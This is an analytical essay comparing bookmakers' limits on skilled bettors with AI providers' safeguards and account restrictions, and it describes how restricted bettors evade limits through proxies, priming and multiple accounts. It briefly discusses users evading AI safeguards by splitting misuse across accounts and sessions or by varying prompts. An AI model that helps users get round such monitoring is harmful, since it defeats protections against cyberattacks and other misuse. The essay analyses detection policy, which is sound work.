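# Restricting skilled bettors and restricting AI users: what account limits do to detection and disguise

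## Why bookmakers and AI providers restrict some of their customers

Many bookmakers limit the bets of customers who win steadily or look likely to. The most such a customer can stake on a football match may drop from several hundred pounds to a few. Similarly, AI providers may give a user whose requests touch on hacking or virology an answer from a weaker model, or close the account. Restricted customers in both industries have a motive to come back disguised as someone else. Bookmakers have dealt with such customers for longer, so their experience may help predict how account limits affect what AI providers know about their users.

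The comparison between bookmakers and AI providers is limited because a bookmaker restricts customers who cost it money, while an AI provider may be trying to stop a customer from hurting other people. If restriction drives people into disguise, both firms lose information. That loss can be worth accepting if the restriction prevents a cyberattack, even where the money a bookmaker saves doesn't justify it.

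### How a bookmaker earns its margin

Online bookmakers mostly offer fixed odds. In the decimal form common in Europe, odds of 2 mean that a winning $1 bet returns $2, stake included. Dividing one by the odds gives the implied probability, which is the chance of winning at which the bet breaks even. For a match between two equal players the fair odds are 2 on each, and the implied probabilities add up to 100%. *Expected Values and Variances in Bookmaker Payouts* gives the standard example of what a bookmaker offers instead: 1.9 on each player. Each implied probability is then 52.6%, and the two add up to 105.3%. If the bookmaker takes $1 on each player, it collects $2, pays out $1.90 and keeps 10 cents, or 5% of the money staked. The same figure comes straight from the odds:

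margin = 1 − 1 / (1/1.9 + 1/1.9) = 0.05

The economist Karl Whelan points out that this formula is exact only when the bookmaker applies the same margin to every outcome. He acknowledges in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* that bookmakers typically don't. They take a larger margin on outsiders, and *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* found that people betting on soccer and tennis lose more on average than the formula predicts.

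Bookmakers do not need equal sums bet on each player, although equal sums make the arithmetic easier. Whelan argues in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* that they set odds to maximise profit rather than to earn the same amount whoever wins. The important figure is the expected profit on each bet, which for a $1 bet at odds O is 1 − pO before costs, where p is the outcome's true probability. If p is 0.5 and O is 1.9, the expected profit is 5 cents, whichever player the customer picks.

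The bookmaker can misjudge the players' true chances. Suppose one player's chance of winning is really 55%. Every dollar bet on her loses the bookmaker 4.5 cents on average (1 − 0.55 × 1.9), and every dollar bet on her opponent earns it 14.5 cents. Customers who pick at random bet about equally on both players, so the bookmaker still averages 5 cents per dollar. The mistake costs it money when customers can tell which price is too generous and bet only on that one.

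A sharp bettor is a customer whose bets are good enough to make money from the bookmaker over the long run. A recreational bettor bets for entertainment and loses on average, though many don't expect to. The recreational bettors studied in *The rise of sports betting* expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar wagered. Because wins and losses depend so much on luck, a common measure of skill is closing-line value, which is how much better a customer's odds were than the closing line. The closing line is the last odds offered before the event starts, and it is usually the best available estimate of the true chances.

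Bookmakers also have reason to dislike customers who are sensitive to the odds, regardless of how well they forecast. *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) models a bookmaker without competitors, which sets its odds by multiplying the break-even odds by ε/(ε + 1). Here ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which betting grows when the odds improve by 1%. The bookmaker offers close to fair odds when customers are very sensitive to them, but can offer much worse odds when they are not. In one worked example, an 80% favourite gets odds of 1.18 where 1.25 would be fair, and a 20% outsider gets 4.08 where 5 would be fair, because people who back outsiders will accept worse odds.

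A retail bookmaker can earn little from a customer who shops around. Hegarty and Whelan describe retail bookmakers in Europe that keep high margins, compete through marketing and promotions, and limit or ban people who seem to be seeking out the best odds. Other bookmakers accept large bets from professionals at thin margins and make their money on volume. A retail bookmaker may therefore want to exclude a customer who looks for the best odds before it knows whether that customer is good at predicting results.

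*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes a test of a betting strategy with real money, at a fixed $50 a bet. Within a few months, bookmakers had severely limited the researchers' accounts. Some wagers had to wait for "manual inspection". In most cases the bookmaker refused the bet or proposed a stake below $50, and the researchers gave up the experiment.

### What an AI provider can see

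AI providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models through chat products for people and through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model and receive the answers. To use Anthropic's API, a customer opens an account and creates an API key, according to Anthropic's *API overview*. The key is a secret string of characters that the customer's software must send with every request, much as a bookmaker's website requires a login. It links each request to the organisation that holds the account.

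An API key identifies the paying customer, who is often not the person using the model. A firm that builds a homework app on the API may have thousands of pupils behind one account. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such firms attach a "safety identifier" to each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. Other customers reach the models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If a key is stolen, the provider cannot at first distinguish the thief from the owner.

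Providers can still see much of what passes through an account. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is needed to prevent harm. The logs may include prompts, responses and the output of safety classifiers, which are automated systems used to assess whether a request or response is dangerous. Approved business customers can have their content excluded from the logs under an option called zero data retention.

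That arrangement has become harder to maintain because a single request often reveals little. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator could ask any of these questions, but together they may outline an attack. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had been promised none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites attacks that consist of hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, which are noticeable only when many requests are examined together.

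Business customers disliked the change, and both companies have since offered a compromise in which the customer can hold the data. OpenAI's system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's version, in which automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's own staff.

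Every bet settles, usually within days, so a bookmaker finds out whether the customer was right. But an AI provider that answers a question about a software flaw may never learn whether the person repaired the flaw or exploited it.

### Four forms of restriction

Restrictions in both trades take four forms: a smaller allowance, a worse product, a temporary block and a ban. For betting, the best count comes from Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, which asked some of the largest online operators for data on accounts active in 2024. The law firm Wiggin summarises the results in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*. The operators had restricted 643,779 of almost 15 million accounts (4.31%) for commercial reasons, many of them in more than one way.

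The most common restriction in betting is a smaller allowance. The bookmaker assigns the customer a stake factor, the share of the normal maximum bet that this customer may place. With a stake factor of 0.1, a £500 maximum becomes £50. Operators had cut the stake factor on 62% of the restricted accounts, and according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, almost 60% of the accounts with a cut had a stake factor of 0.1 or less. *Gaming commission doesn't want average bettor limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports from a meeting of the Massachusetts regulator that operators in the state also raise the limits of customers who lose.

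The closest equivalent to a bookmaker's stake factor on an AI account is a cap on requests per minute or monthly spending. Anthropic says its caps are meant to prevent misuse and manage capacity. Every API customer has them and can ask for higher ones, so a low cap does not in itself indicate suspicion, whereas a low stake factor usually does.

A restricted customer may instead keep the account and get a worse product. Bookmakers barred 6% of the restricted accounts from particular markets, and the Gambling Commission's *Free bets and account restrictions in relation to sports betting* also mentions restrictions that reduce the odds available to a player. AI providers use fallback, sending a flagged request to a less capable model than the one the user chose. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker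 Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. It did the same with suspected distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of the flagged requests were harmless, and Anthropic said it had accepted these errors to release the model sooner. Unlike a stake factor, which reflects a bookmaker's judgement of a customer, fallback is triggered by an individual request.

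Temporary blocks are easier to find among AI providers than among bookmakers. OpenAI may limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and it warns that legitimate security research will occasionally trigger these limits. The closest equivalent in betting is the withdrawal of betting facilities, found on 19% of the restricted accounts. The account stays open but the customer cannot bet, with no guarantee that the block will end.

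Operators had closed 52% of the restricted accounts, often after cutting the stake factor. British bookmakers are allowed to do this for purely commercial reasons, because nobody has a right to bet and, as Wiggin notes, success at gambling is not a protected characteristic. OpenAI has described a similar series of steps for GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly scored as high-risk got an error and a warning email. If the requests continued, usually for more than seven days, it lost access to the model, and OpenAI could then block the whole account. OpenAI's grounds for deactivating accounts include getting around access restrictions and improperly sharing accounts or keys, so trying to escape one restriction can lead to a ban.

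AI providers also loosen restrictions for some customers. Under trusted access, a provider checks a user's identity and purpose, then gives them a model with fewer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations.

### Three claims to test

To expect AI accounts to go the way of betting accounts is to argue by analogy. The argument comes down to three claims, and any of them could hold for betting and fail for AI:

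1. Restriction selects against visible skill, not against skill itself.
2. It pushes restricted customers to split their activity over several accounts and to imitate ordinary users.
3. It therefore makes later detection harder and more expensive.

The British figures give some initial support to the claim about visible skill. Of the restricted accounts, 47% were in lifetime profit, compared with 25% of all accounts, so bookmakers were finding winners more often than chance would. But more than half of the accounts they restricted had lost money, and the same figures imply that about 92% of the accounts in profit were unrestricted. Neither number settles the matter, because a losing account may belong to a skilled bettor who has been unlucky, and most of the unrestricted winners are probably lucky amateurs. AI classifiers can mainly detect the content of a request, and Anthropic acknowledges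 that the same query can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from a criminal.

In betting, splitting relies on proxy bettors, also called beards or mules, who place bets for someone else. One form of imitation is priming, which means placing deliberately poor bets so that the bookmaker profiles the account as a loser's. The AI counterpart of a string of proxies is an account cluster, a set of accounts that one actor controls or coordinates. Anthropic reports that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across multiple sessions and accounts. This is not yet evidence for the claim that restriction causes the spreading, because a state-sponsored hacking group might use many accounts even if no one had ever restricted it.

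Some restricted customers will leave. Displacement is the move of restricted activity to another account, provider or market, and it can involve harmless users as well as dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. The Gambling Commission also worries that commercial restrictions may push bettors towards illegal operators or into holding multiple accounts, which undermines controls meant to prevent crime. So far it has said that it needs to understand this risk, but has not found that it is happening.

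Whether detection gets harder overall depends on which side loses more from the disguise. A bettor who primes an account by placing bad bets at a 5% margin loses at least $50, on average, for every $1,000 staked, and has to recover that from good bets. Restriction can discourage people by raising such costs, even when it fails to identify them. Anthropic defends its safeguards partly on this basis. It doubts that it can rule out every method of bypassing them, and aims to make the remaining methods slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

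Even if all three claims were true of AI accounts, it would not follow that providers should restrict less. In the example above, a sharp bettor with $1,000 to stake costs the bookmaker $45 on average, and the bookmaker can decide whether learning that its odds were wrong is worth $45. An AI provider has no such figure for a user who wants help with a pathogen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies blocking a good deal of harmless biology because misuse could be catastrophic, and preventing a loss of that size may matter more than knowing somewhat more about one's customers. The argument is weaker where a restriction mainly serves to manage capacity or to keep a competitor from copying the model, because the provider's position is then much closer to the bookmaker's.

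## How bookmakers identify skilled customers and cut their stakes

Bookmakers estimate early what each customer will be worth to them and revise the estimate as bets come in, because proving skill from results can take years, and they would be paying out in the meantime. *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts* (How Gambling Works) describes this worth as the amount a person is likely to lose over the life of the account. Bookmakers may raise limits for customers with high estimates, since a few heavy losers supply much of the revenue. *Inside the Algorithms Sportsbooks Use to Track Bettors* (Pompliano, 2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* figures showing that VIPs made up 0.5% of the bookmaker PointsBet's customers and brought in more than 70% of its revenue in 2019 and 2020.

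### Sign-up and the first bets

Licensed bookmakers have to check their customers' identities, partly to prevent money laundering, so they know a good deal about a customer before the first bet. Pompliano, who spoke to professional bettors and to people who had worked in bookmakers' trading and marketing departments, reports that bookmakers use this information to estimate what an account is worth as soon as it opens. The estimate draws on the customer's date of birth, address, device, location and payment method. But these details are weak evidence of betting skill, and the bookmaker learns much more from the first bets.

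In September 2024 ten operators told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission what they look for. According to the commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), Jeremy Kolman, a lawyer for BetMGM, said that the company looks at identifiable betting patterns as well as results. Cory Fox of FanDuel mentioned the markets a customer chooses, the types of bet and their outcomes. Ken Fuchs of Caesars said that the company is not concerned when a customer wins a large sum after a run of losses, but it does watch for software that places rapid bets through a real customer's account.

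The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes slides in which Dustin Gouker, a consultant, lists the main reasons for limiting a customer. One is winning or beating the closing line. Another is arbitrage, which means betting on every outcome at different bookmakers when their odds disagree. If one bookmaker offers 2.10 on a tennis player and another offers 2.10 on her opponent, betting $50 on each costs $100 and returns $105 whoever wins. Gouker also lists automated betting, syndicate betting, and courtsiding, which means betting on a point after it has ended but before the bookmaker's data feed updates. An arbitrageur or courtsider may have no talent for forecasting, but can cost the bookmaker money just as a good forecaster does.

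Bookmakers can spot syndicates because their members bet alike. Rex Beyers, a veteran bookmaker interviewed for *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (Edelstein, 2025), says that a new tipster with a few followers would at first go unnoticed. Bookmakers become suspicious once the same accounts keep making the same bets, or win enough to attract attention. Staff then check whether the accounts are in the same state and bet at the same moment.

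Followers of a good tipster have little choice about when to bet. Right Angle Sports, which sells tips, texts its subscribers to prepare a bet and then tells them when to place it, and the odds may last between one and ten seconds. Some of the bets it tells them to prepare are decoys. Beyers worked for an offshore bookmaker that subscribed to such services around 2010, and he assumes that the largest American bookmakers do so now. He would also separate a subscriber's tipped bets from the subscriber's own ideas and put a note on the account telling colleagues to take only the tipped bets seriously.

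### How closing-line value exposes skill

For Beyers, the early sign of a sharp bettor is less that the bets win than that they beat the final odds. Closing-line value measures this for each bet:

closing-line value = odds taken / closing odds − 1

A customer who takes odds of 2.10 on a team whose odds close at 2.00 has a closing-line value of 2.10/2.00 − 1, or 5%. If the odds had closed at 2.20, the value would be −4.5%. The bookmaker can calculate this value as soon as the match starts, because it doesn't depend on who wins.

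The measure is also much less noisy than profit, as Buchdahl explains in *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*. A $1 bet at even odds wins or loses a whole dollar, and a small edge is hard to see behind swings of that size. Closing-line value usually moves by a few percentage points from one bet to the next. For an average to stand k standard errors above zero, the number of bets has to be about

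n = (k × spread / average)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of a single bet. The standard error is the uncertainty in the average, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of bets. The inputs in this table are illustrative:

| Measure | Average per bet | Spread per bet | Bets for 2 standard errors | Bets for 4 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at even odds | 3% | 100% | about 4,400 | about 17,800 |
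| Closing-line value, narrow spread | 3% | 5% | about 11 | about 44 |
| Closing-line value, wider spread | 3% | 10% | about 44 | about 178 |

Buchdahl puts the typical spread at about 10%, so 44 bets may be more realistic than 11. A customer who bets five times a day places 44 bets in nine days, whereas a bookmaker relying on profit would need almost two and a half years of betting for the same assurance. The calculation assumes that the bets are independent, and ten bets that all rely on the same injury news provide less evidence than ten separate judgements.

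Two standard errors is also a lenient test for a firm with millions of customers. Out of a million people with no ability to beat the closing line, about 23,000 would pass by luck, compared with about 30 at four standard errors. The stricter test requires four times as many bets, but an active customer still places that many within weeks. A bookmaker that acts after a dozen bets has presumably decided that losing some harmless customers costs less than waiting.

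Beating the closing line does not guarantee a profit. Whelan, in *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, collected American bookmakers' odds on 3,670 professional basketball games and sorted them into ten groups by closing-line value. The second-best group averaged a closing-line value of 5% and a profit of only 0.2%. Only the best group made a substantial profit, 11.4%. The closing odds still contain the bookmaker's margin, about 4.5% in this market, and a bet has to overcome it:

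expected return = (1 + closing-line value) × (1 − margin) − 1

With a closing-line value of 5%, this gives a return of 0.3% per bet, close to what Whelan observed. With a closing-line value of 3%, the customer loses about 1.6% per bet. The table above therefore applies to closing odds with the margin removed. Measured against Whelan's basketball odds, a customer with a true 3% edge would have an average closing-line value of almost 8% and would stand out even sooner.

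A bookmaker that limits everyone who beats the closing line will thus limit some customers who would have lost money to it. An executive of the bookmaker Fanatics told the Massachusetts regulator that nearly half of its limited customers were losing when it limited them, and Edelstein quotes the explanation: "We're looking at the way they're wagering." Some of those customers may have been skilled bettors having bad luck, and others may have beaten the closing line by too little to cover the bookmaker's margin.

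### An experiment with real accounts

A customer can attract limits without forecasting anything. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Lisandro Kaunitz, Shenjun Zhong and Javier Kreiner didn't try to predict football matches. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers, on the theory that the average would be close to the truth, and looked for a bookmaker whose odds were far out of line. With p standing for one divided by the average odds, their rule was to bet when

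best available odds > 1 / (p − 0.05)

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, p is 0.5 and the rule is to bet at any odds above 2.22. The rule subtracts 0.05 from p because bookmakers' margins make every outcome look more likely than it is. In the historical data, home wins happened about 3.4 percentage points less often than the average odds implied, so the true chance in this example is about 46.6%, and a bet at 2.25 has an expected return of 4.9%.

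The researchers tested the rule on ten years of closing odds, then on six months of odds from the last hours before kick-off. Next, they tested it on live odds without betting ("paper trading"), and finally they bet real money.

| Test | Bets | Profit at $50 a bet | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
| Odds one to five hours before kick-off, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% |
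| Paper trading, 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real money, 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 7.2% |

The researchers print 8.5% for the return on real money, but $957.50 on 265 bets of $50 comes to 7.2%.

For comparison, they simulated a bettor who picked outcomes at random but always took the best odds on offer. This bettor lost 3.3% at the closing odds but broke even, with a return of 0.2%, at odds from the last hours before kick-off. In the second case, shopping around was enough to cancel the bookmakers' margin, which helps explain why retail bookmakers dislike customers who do it.

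The simulations are good evidence that the rule worked. The live betting adds little evidence, because the real-money profit was only about one standard error above zero. Even with paper trading included, random betting would have done as well about one time in 11. The bookmakers that limited the accounts can hardly have inferred skill from 265 results spread over several firms. They more likely noticed accounts that bet only when a bookmaker's odds were unusually generous.

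On the betting slips the researchers reproduce, William Hill would accept about $24 of the intended $50, Interwetten $11.11, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25. The slips don't show what a new customer could have staked on the same matches, and bookmakers set low maximums for everyone on minor games. The limits also spoiled the experiment. The researchers suspected that bookmakers were not refusing bets at random, so the remaining bets could have been worse than the full set the rule had selected.

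### From the score to the stake factor

At BetMGM, the trading team, which can see account activity, decides whose limits to cut. When a commissioner asked what makes someone an "advantage player", the industry's term for a customer it wants to limit, Kolman replied that there was no specific definition and that staff weigh many factors together. He did not know whether artificial intelligence was involved. The regulator put that question to every operator in writing in April 2025, promising confidentiality. After a *New York Times* investigation of DraftKings, it later ordered a survey of how every licensed bookmaker in the state uses AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*).

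The bookmaker multiplies its maximum stake for each market by the customer's stake factor. With a factor of 0.02, a £2,000 maximum on a big football match becomes £40, and a £100 maximum on an obscure tennis match becomes £2. Customers can sometimes see the difference. The journalist Jeff Edelstein told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission that FanDuel had shown one maximum for a bet before login and a different, personal maximum afterwards. A customer may also have different factors for different sports. Jake List of DraftKings said that the company tailors its limits to a player's behaviour and leaves the rest of the platform open.

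Cutting the stake cuts the expected loss in proportion. A sharp bettor who costs the bookmaker $45 on $1,000 of bets costs it 90 cents if a stake factor of 0.02 reduces those bets to $20. Fox pointed out that FanDuel still accepts the smaller bets and learns from them. He and BetMGM's Sarah Brennan also argued that limiting a few customers benefits the rest, because the bookmaker can then offer more markets, higher maximums and better odds. That is plausible, since a bookmaker that fears sharp bettors has to protect itself somehow, but individual limits are not the only way, as a few bookmakers accept sharp bettors and still make money.

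Bookmakers can cut a skilled customer's stakes quickly. The professional bettor who writes How Gambling Works had three accounts limited within one week in early 2022, and one of the bookmakers would accept nothing over $50. A friend recommended priming, which means placing bets that make an account look like a recreational customer's. In Britain, Andi Peters, a former partner in an accountancy firm, estimates that account restrictions have reduced his betting to about 5% of its level ten years ago. He complained to Racing Post, in *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, that bookmakers refuse him bets at odds they would happily give his wife or son.

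Operators keep some accounts at reduced stakes and later close others. Among restricted British accounts, 62% had a cut stake factor and 52% were closed, so at least 14% had both, and the true share could be much larger. Firms differ a good deal in their practice. In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (2025), Andrew Rhodes, then the Gambling Commission's chief executive, reports that several operators never close accounts for commercial reasons and that some rely almost entirely on stake factors.

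### Who gets limited in Massachusetts

Unusually, the Massachusetts regulator has checked whether limits follow closing-line value across a whole market. In December 2024 it asked every licensed operator how many accounts it had and how many had a normal stake factor of 1. For each account with a higher or lower factor, it asked for the factor, the closing-line value and whether the customer had a VIP host, a member of staff who looks after valued customers. In June 2025 it asked for the same details again for the same accounts. Carrie Torrisi, head of the regulator's sports betting division, presented the results that September.

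On average, operators had limited 0.64% of accounts. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have a reduced factor, and those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. Very few limited customers were VIPs, a status far more common among customers with raised limits. This fits what the operators had said about judging how people bet. It is harder to reconcile with Fuchs's assurance to the commissioners that customers were not being banned for winning, if a 99% cut counts as close to a ban.

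Most stake factors had not changed after six months, even where the customer's closing-line value had changed substantially. One explanation is that operators rarely look at an account again once they have classified it. One option Torrisi put to the commissioners would require staff to review every limited account by hand twice a year. Another explanation is that operators don't trust short-term changes. If closing-line value has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points per bet, its average over 25 bets has a standard error of two percentage points, so a fairly large change can be due to chance. Either way, a customer who starts to bet less skilfully cannot count on getting the old limit back.

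The Massachusetts Gaming Commission published no correlation coefficient for closing-line value and stake factor, so readers cannot tell how strongly the two are linked. Outsiders cannot calculate it themselves because the operators supplied their data voluntarily and in confidence. The figures also count accounts rather than people, so someone limited by several operators may be counted more than once.

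The regulator also didn't ask for the closing-line value of customers with a stake factor of 1, who are presumably the great majority. It could therefore compare limited customers with favoured ones, but could not find out how many sharp bettors the operators had missed. The correlation could be the same whether a bookmaker caught a tenth of its sharp bettors or nearly all of them.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that commissioners asked for a draft rule on notifying customers who have been limited, and for more information on how operators make their decisions.

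### How deep the cuts go

British operators appear to limit a larger share of their customers. They had cut the stake factor on 2.68% of accounts active in 2024, about four times the Massachusetts figure. Part of the gap may arise because the Gambling Commission asked only about active accounts, while Massachusetts asked about all accounts registered since betting began there, which would include many that nobody uses any more.

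The depth of the cuts is similar in the two places. The regulators used different bands, but the bands can be combined into three:

| Share of the normal maximum stake | Britain | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 22.4% | 12.7% |
| 1% to 49% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| 50% to 99% | 13.5% | 17.7% |

The published percentages for the British bands add up to 101.6%, so they are approximate. Within the middle band, most of the Massachusetts accounts were limited to less than a quarter of the normal maximum. In Britain, more than a third of all accounts with a cut were limited to between 1% and 9% of the normal maximum. Small cuts are evidently uncommon. A bookmaker could slow a customer down by halving the maximum, but most of these customers can stake too little to bet seriously with the account.

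### Lucky winners and unlucky experts

The British regulator did not collect closing-line values, so its data have to be read through profit and loss. The exact shares in lifetime profit, counting only settled bets, were 46.78% of the 643,779 restricted accounts and 25.42% of all 14,923,840 active accounts, restricted ones included. From the figures that Rhodes gives, one can work out how often operators restricted winners and losers:

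- Accounts in profit: 301,160 restricted out of 3,793,640, or 7.9%.
- Accounts in loss: 330,194 restricted out of 10,825,754, or 3.1%.

An account in profit was about two and a half times as likely to be restricted as one in loss. Operators still did not restrict most accounts in profit, but luck alone could produce that many winners.

If no customer had any skill, and each had placed about 160 bets at odds of 1.9 on outcomes with a 50% chance, roughly a quarter would still be ahead, about the same share as in the British data. That share would fall slowly as customers placed more bets, from 31% after 100 bets to 5% after 1,000. A sharp bettor with a 3% edge at even odds has only a 58% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, and 82% after 1,000. If one customer in 50 were that sharp, sharp bettors would hold fewer than 4% of the winning accounts after 100 bets.

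On those assumptions, restricting 8% of winning accounts could catch every sharp bettor among them, along with an equal number of lucky amateurs. It could also miss nearly all the sharp bettors. The British figures are consistent with either outcome.

Even the gap between 47% and 25% is weaker evidence than it looks, because most customers who are ahead early fall into loss if they keep betting, while an account closed when it is ahead stays in profit. If a bookmaker closed some of the unskilled accounts in this example at random after 20 bets, 41% of the closed accounts would be in profit. Operators probably do better than random, given the Massachusetts findings, but the British comparison alone doesn't establish that.

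### Why bettors report far more restrictions

Racing Post surveyed almost 10,000 bettors. In its results from January 2025, 31.9% said that a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year, up from 25.6% in the first survey in 2023. Including earlier restrictions, the share was 43.6%. These figures are much higher than the Gambling Commission's figure of 4.31% for 2024.

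The 4.31% figure counts restricted accounts, while the survey counts bettors who have had at least one account restricted. If every account had an independent 4.31% risk, someone with five accounts would have a 20% chance of at least one restriction, and it would take about nine accounts to reach the survey's figure. Some keen bettors have that many, but nine is a lot. The risks are also not independent, since a way of betting that worries one bookmaker is likely to worry the next, and this makes the gap harder to explain by the number of accounts alone.

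Who answered the survey probably explains most of the discrepancy. Readers of a racing newspaper who fill in a survey about betting are likely to follow the odds more closely than the average customer, and those with a grievance have an extra reason to take part. Some may also have counted limits that followed checks on their finances, which the regulator's figures exclude. Racing Post took the discrepancy as a sign that bookmakers concentrate restrictions on customers they consider well informed. Restrictions may be common among those customers, even though more than 95% of active accounts in Britain have no commercial restriction.

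## How restricted bettors hide

When a bookmaker cuts a customer's maximum stake to a few pounds, the customer can give up, move to a firm that tolerates winners, or keep betting in disguise. Those who stay may bet through a proxy, use several accounts, prime their accounts, or imitate a problem gambler, and many combine these methods.

Nobody knows what share of restricted bettors hide. The evidence is mostly interviews and lawsuits, and someone who hides well has little reason to give an interview. In Yardbarker's *When Sharps are blunt*, Isaac Rose-Berman, the professional bettor who writes How Gambling Works, guesses that more than 90% of the people who win "try to look dumb" in some way. His guess covers only bettors who are still winning, so it leaves out everyone who stopped after the first restriction.

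Some bettors would hide even if no bookmaker restricted them. Successful gamblers seldom reveal their bets to rivals, who could take the same odds (Davies, 2025). But restriction is a motive for some. The American gambler Billy Walters recalls in his memoir, *Gambler*, that he took on partners only if they could bet where he couldn't or bet more than he could.

### Proxy bettors

A proxy conceals who chose the bet. The account belongs to a real customer with a genuine betting history, so it passes an identity check. The practice is older than online betting. Robert Walker, who used to run the sportsbook at the Mirage in Las Vegas, told Yardbarker that sharp bettors would get the casino's VIPs to bet for them.

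Walters describes a five-year betting partnership with the golfer Phil Mickelson, though he gives only his own side. Mickelson's two offshore bookmakers would take about $20,000 from Walters on a college game and $50,000 on a professional one, but they would take up to $400,000 from Mickelson on either. Walters paid no fee to bet through Mickelson, and the two men split the stakes and the profit or loss equally. Walters could therefore have up to $200,000 on a college game, about ten times his own limit.

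Walters studied how Mickelson bet, then copied the timing, the amounts and the mix of favourites and underdogs. For six months the bookmakers noticed nothing unusual except that Mickelson was winning far more often. Before long they closed both accounts, telling him that the bets were much more disciplined than usual and could not all be his. They offered to take him back if he bet alone. According to Walters, Mickelson revived a dormant account for the partnership, and the betting continued there.

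Ryan Dudfield sued Tony Bloom, founder of the Starlizard betting syndicate, for $17.5 million that he says is his share of profits. According to Racing Post's *High Court case alleges Tony Bloom's betting empire makes £600m a year*, Dudfield alleges that the syndicate bet through the accounts of "footballers, sportsmen and businessmen", who kept a share of any winnings. The alleged purpose, according to Insider Sport's *Brighton owner rejects betting allegations as political concern grows* (2025), was to get round bookmakers' restrictions on high-stakes bettors.

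Bloom's side has confirmed one such arrangement. His barrister, quoted in Edinburgh Evening News' *Finances settled* (2026), said that Dudfield introduced George Cottrell, an associate of the politician Nigel Farage, to Starlizard in February 2022. Bloom was to keep 60% of the winnings from Cottrell's account and Dudfield was to get 7%, which would leave 33% for Cottrell. Haynes (2026), in *Conservative Donor Is Major Player in Gambling Syndicate*, reports that Bloom admitted in court documents to using Cottrell as a "stalking horse". If the $17.5 million is simply Dudfield's 7%, the accounts would have won $250 million. That estimate depends on Dudfield's claim, and the wider network is still only alleged.

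Proxies can also cheat the people they bet for. The High Court judgment *Alan David Solomon v Alan Spence* (Isaacs, 2026) describes a chain of two proxies. The first, Alan Solomon, had placed bets for sharp bettors for decades. His main client by then was Tom Dry, a professional who bet on tennis and darts and paid him a 1% commission on the stakes. Solomon passed the bets to Alan Spence, a wealthy racehorse owner who had lost several million pounds gambling and who was supposed to place them with ordinary bookmakers.

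Spence secretly kept nearly all the bets himself, in effect acting as the bookmaker. When Solomon had a long winning run in September 2022, Spence told him the bets had gone to an offshore bookmaker who could not pay. The judge found that this bookmaker, "George", did not exist. Solomon had promised to pay Dry's winnings whatever happened, so he risked having to cover the loss himself.

Borrowing an account was expensive in all three of these cases. For a bettor with a 3% edge, a commission of 1% of stakes takes a third of the expected profit. Bloom gave up 40% of the winnings, and Walters gave up half. Three cases are too few to establish the usual rate.

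### The law on betting for someone else

In Britain, the main legal question is whether the proxy is running a business. The Gambling Act 2005 defines a betting intermediary as someone who provides a service designed to help others make or accept bets with each other. Anyone who does this as a business without a licence commits an offence. The lawyer Nick Arron told SBC News (2025) that the definition could cover people who place bets for someone else. The Gambling Commission thinks it does cover a tipster who places bets for third parties in return for payment or commission.

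A favour for a friend is different because the Act exempts people who make or accept bets "otherwise than in the course of a business". Isaacs held that the occasional bet with friends or acquaintances falls outside the offence. He looked for "system, repetition, and continuity", a phrase from an old moneylending case. Solomon's activities had all three. He kept detailed spreadsheets, charged Dry commission, and hoped to profit by adding his own money to his clients' bets.

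The proxy's offence did not cancel the debts. Isaacs awarded Solomon about £259,000 in damages for the bets that Spence failed to place. He also decided that misleading bookmakers about whose bets they were taking was not serious enough to make the claims unenforceable. British proxies who bet for a living therefore risk prosecution, but can still sue for what they are owed. A bookmaker might also refuse to pay out on a bet placed for someone else. Spence's lawyers raised this, but the judge saw no evidence that mainstream bookmakers would have cancelled these bets.

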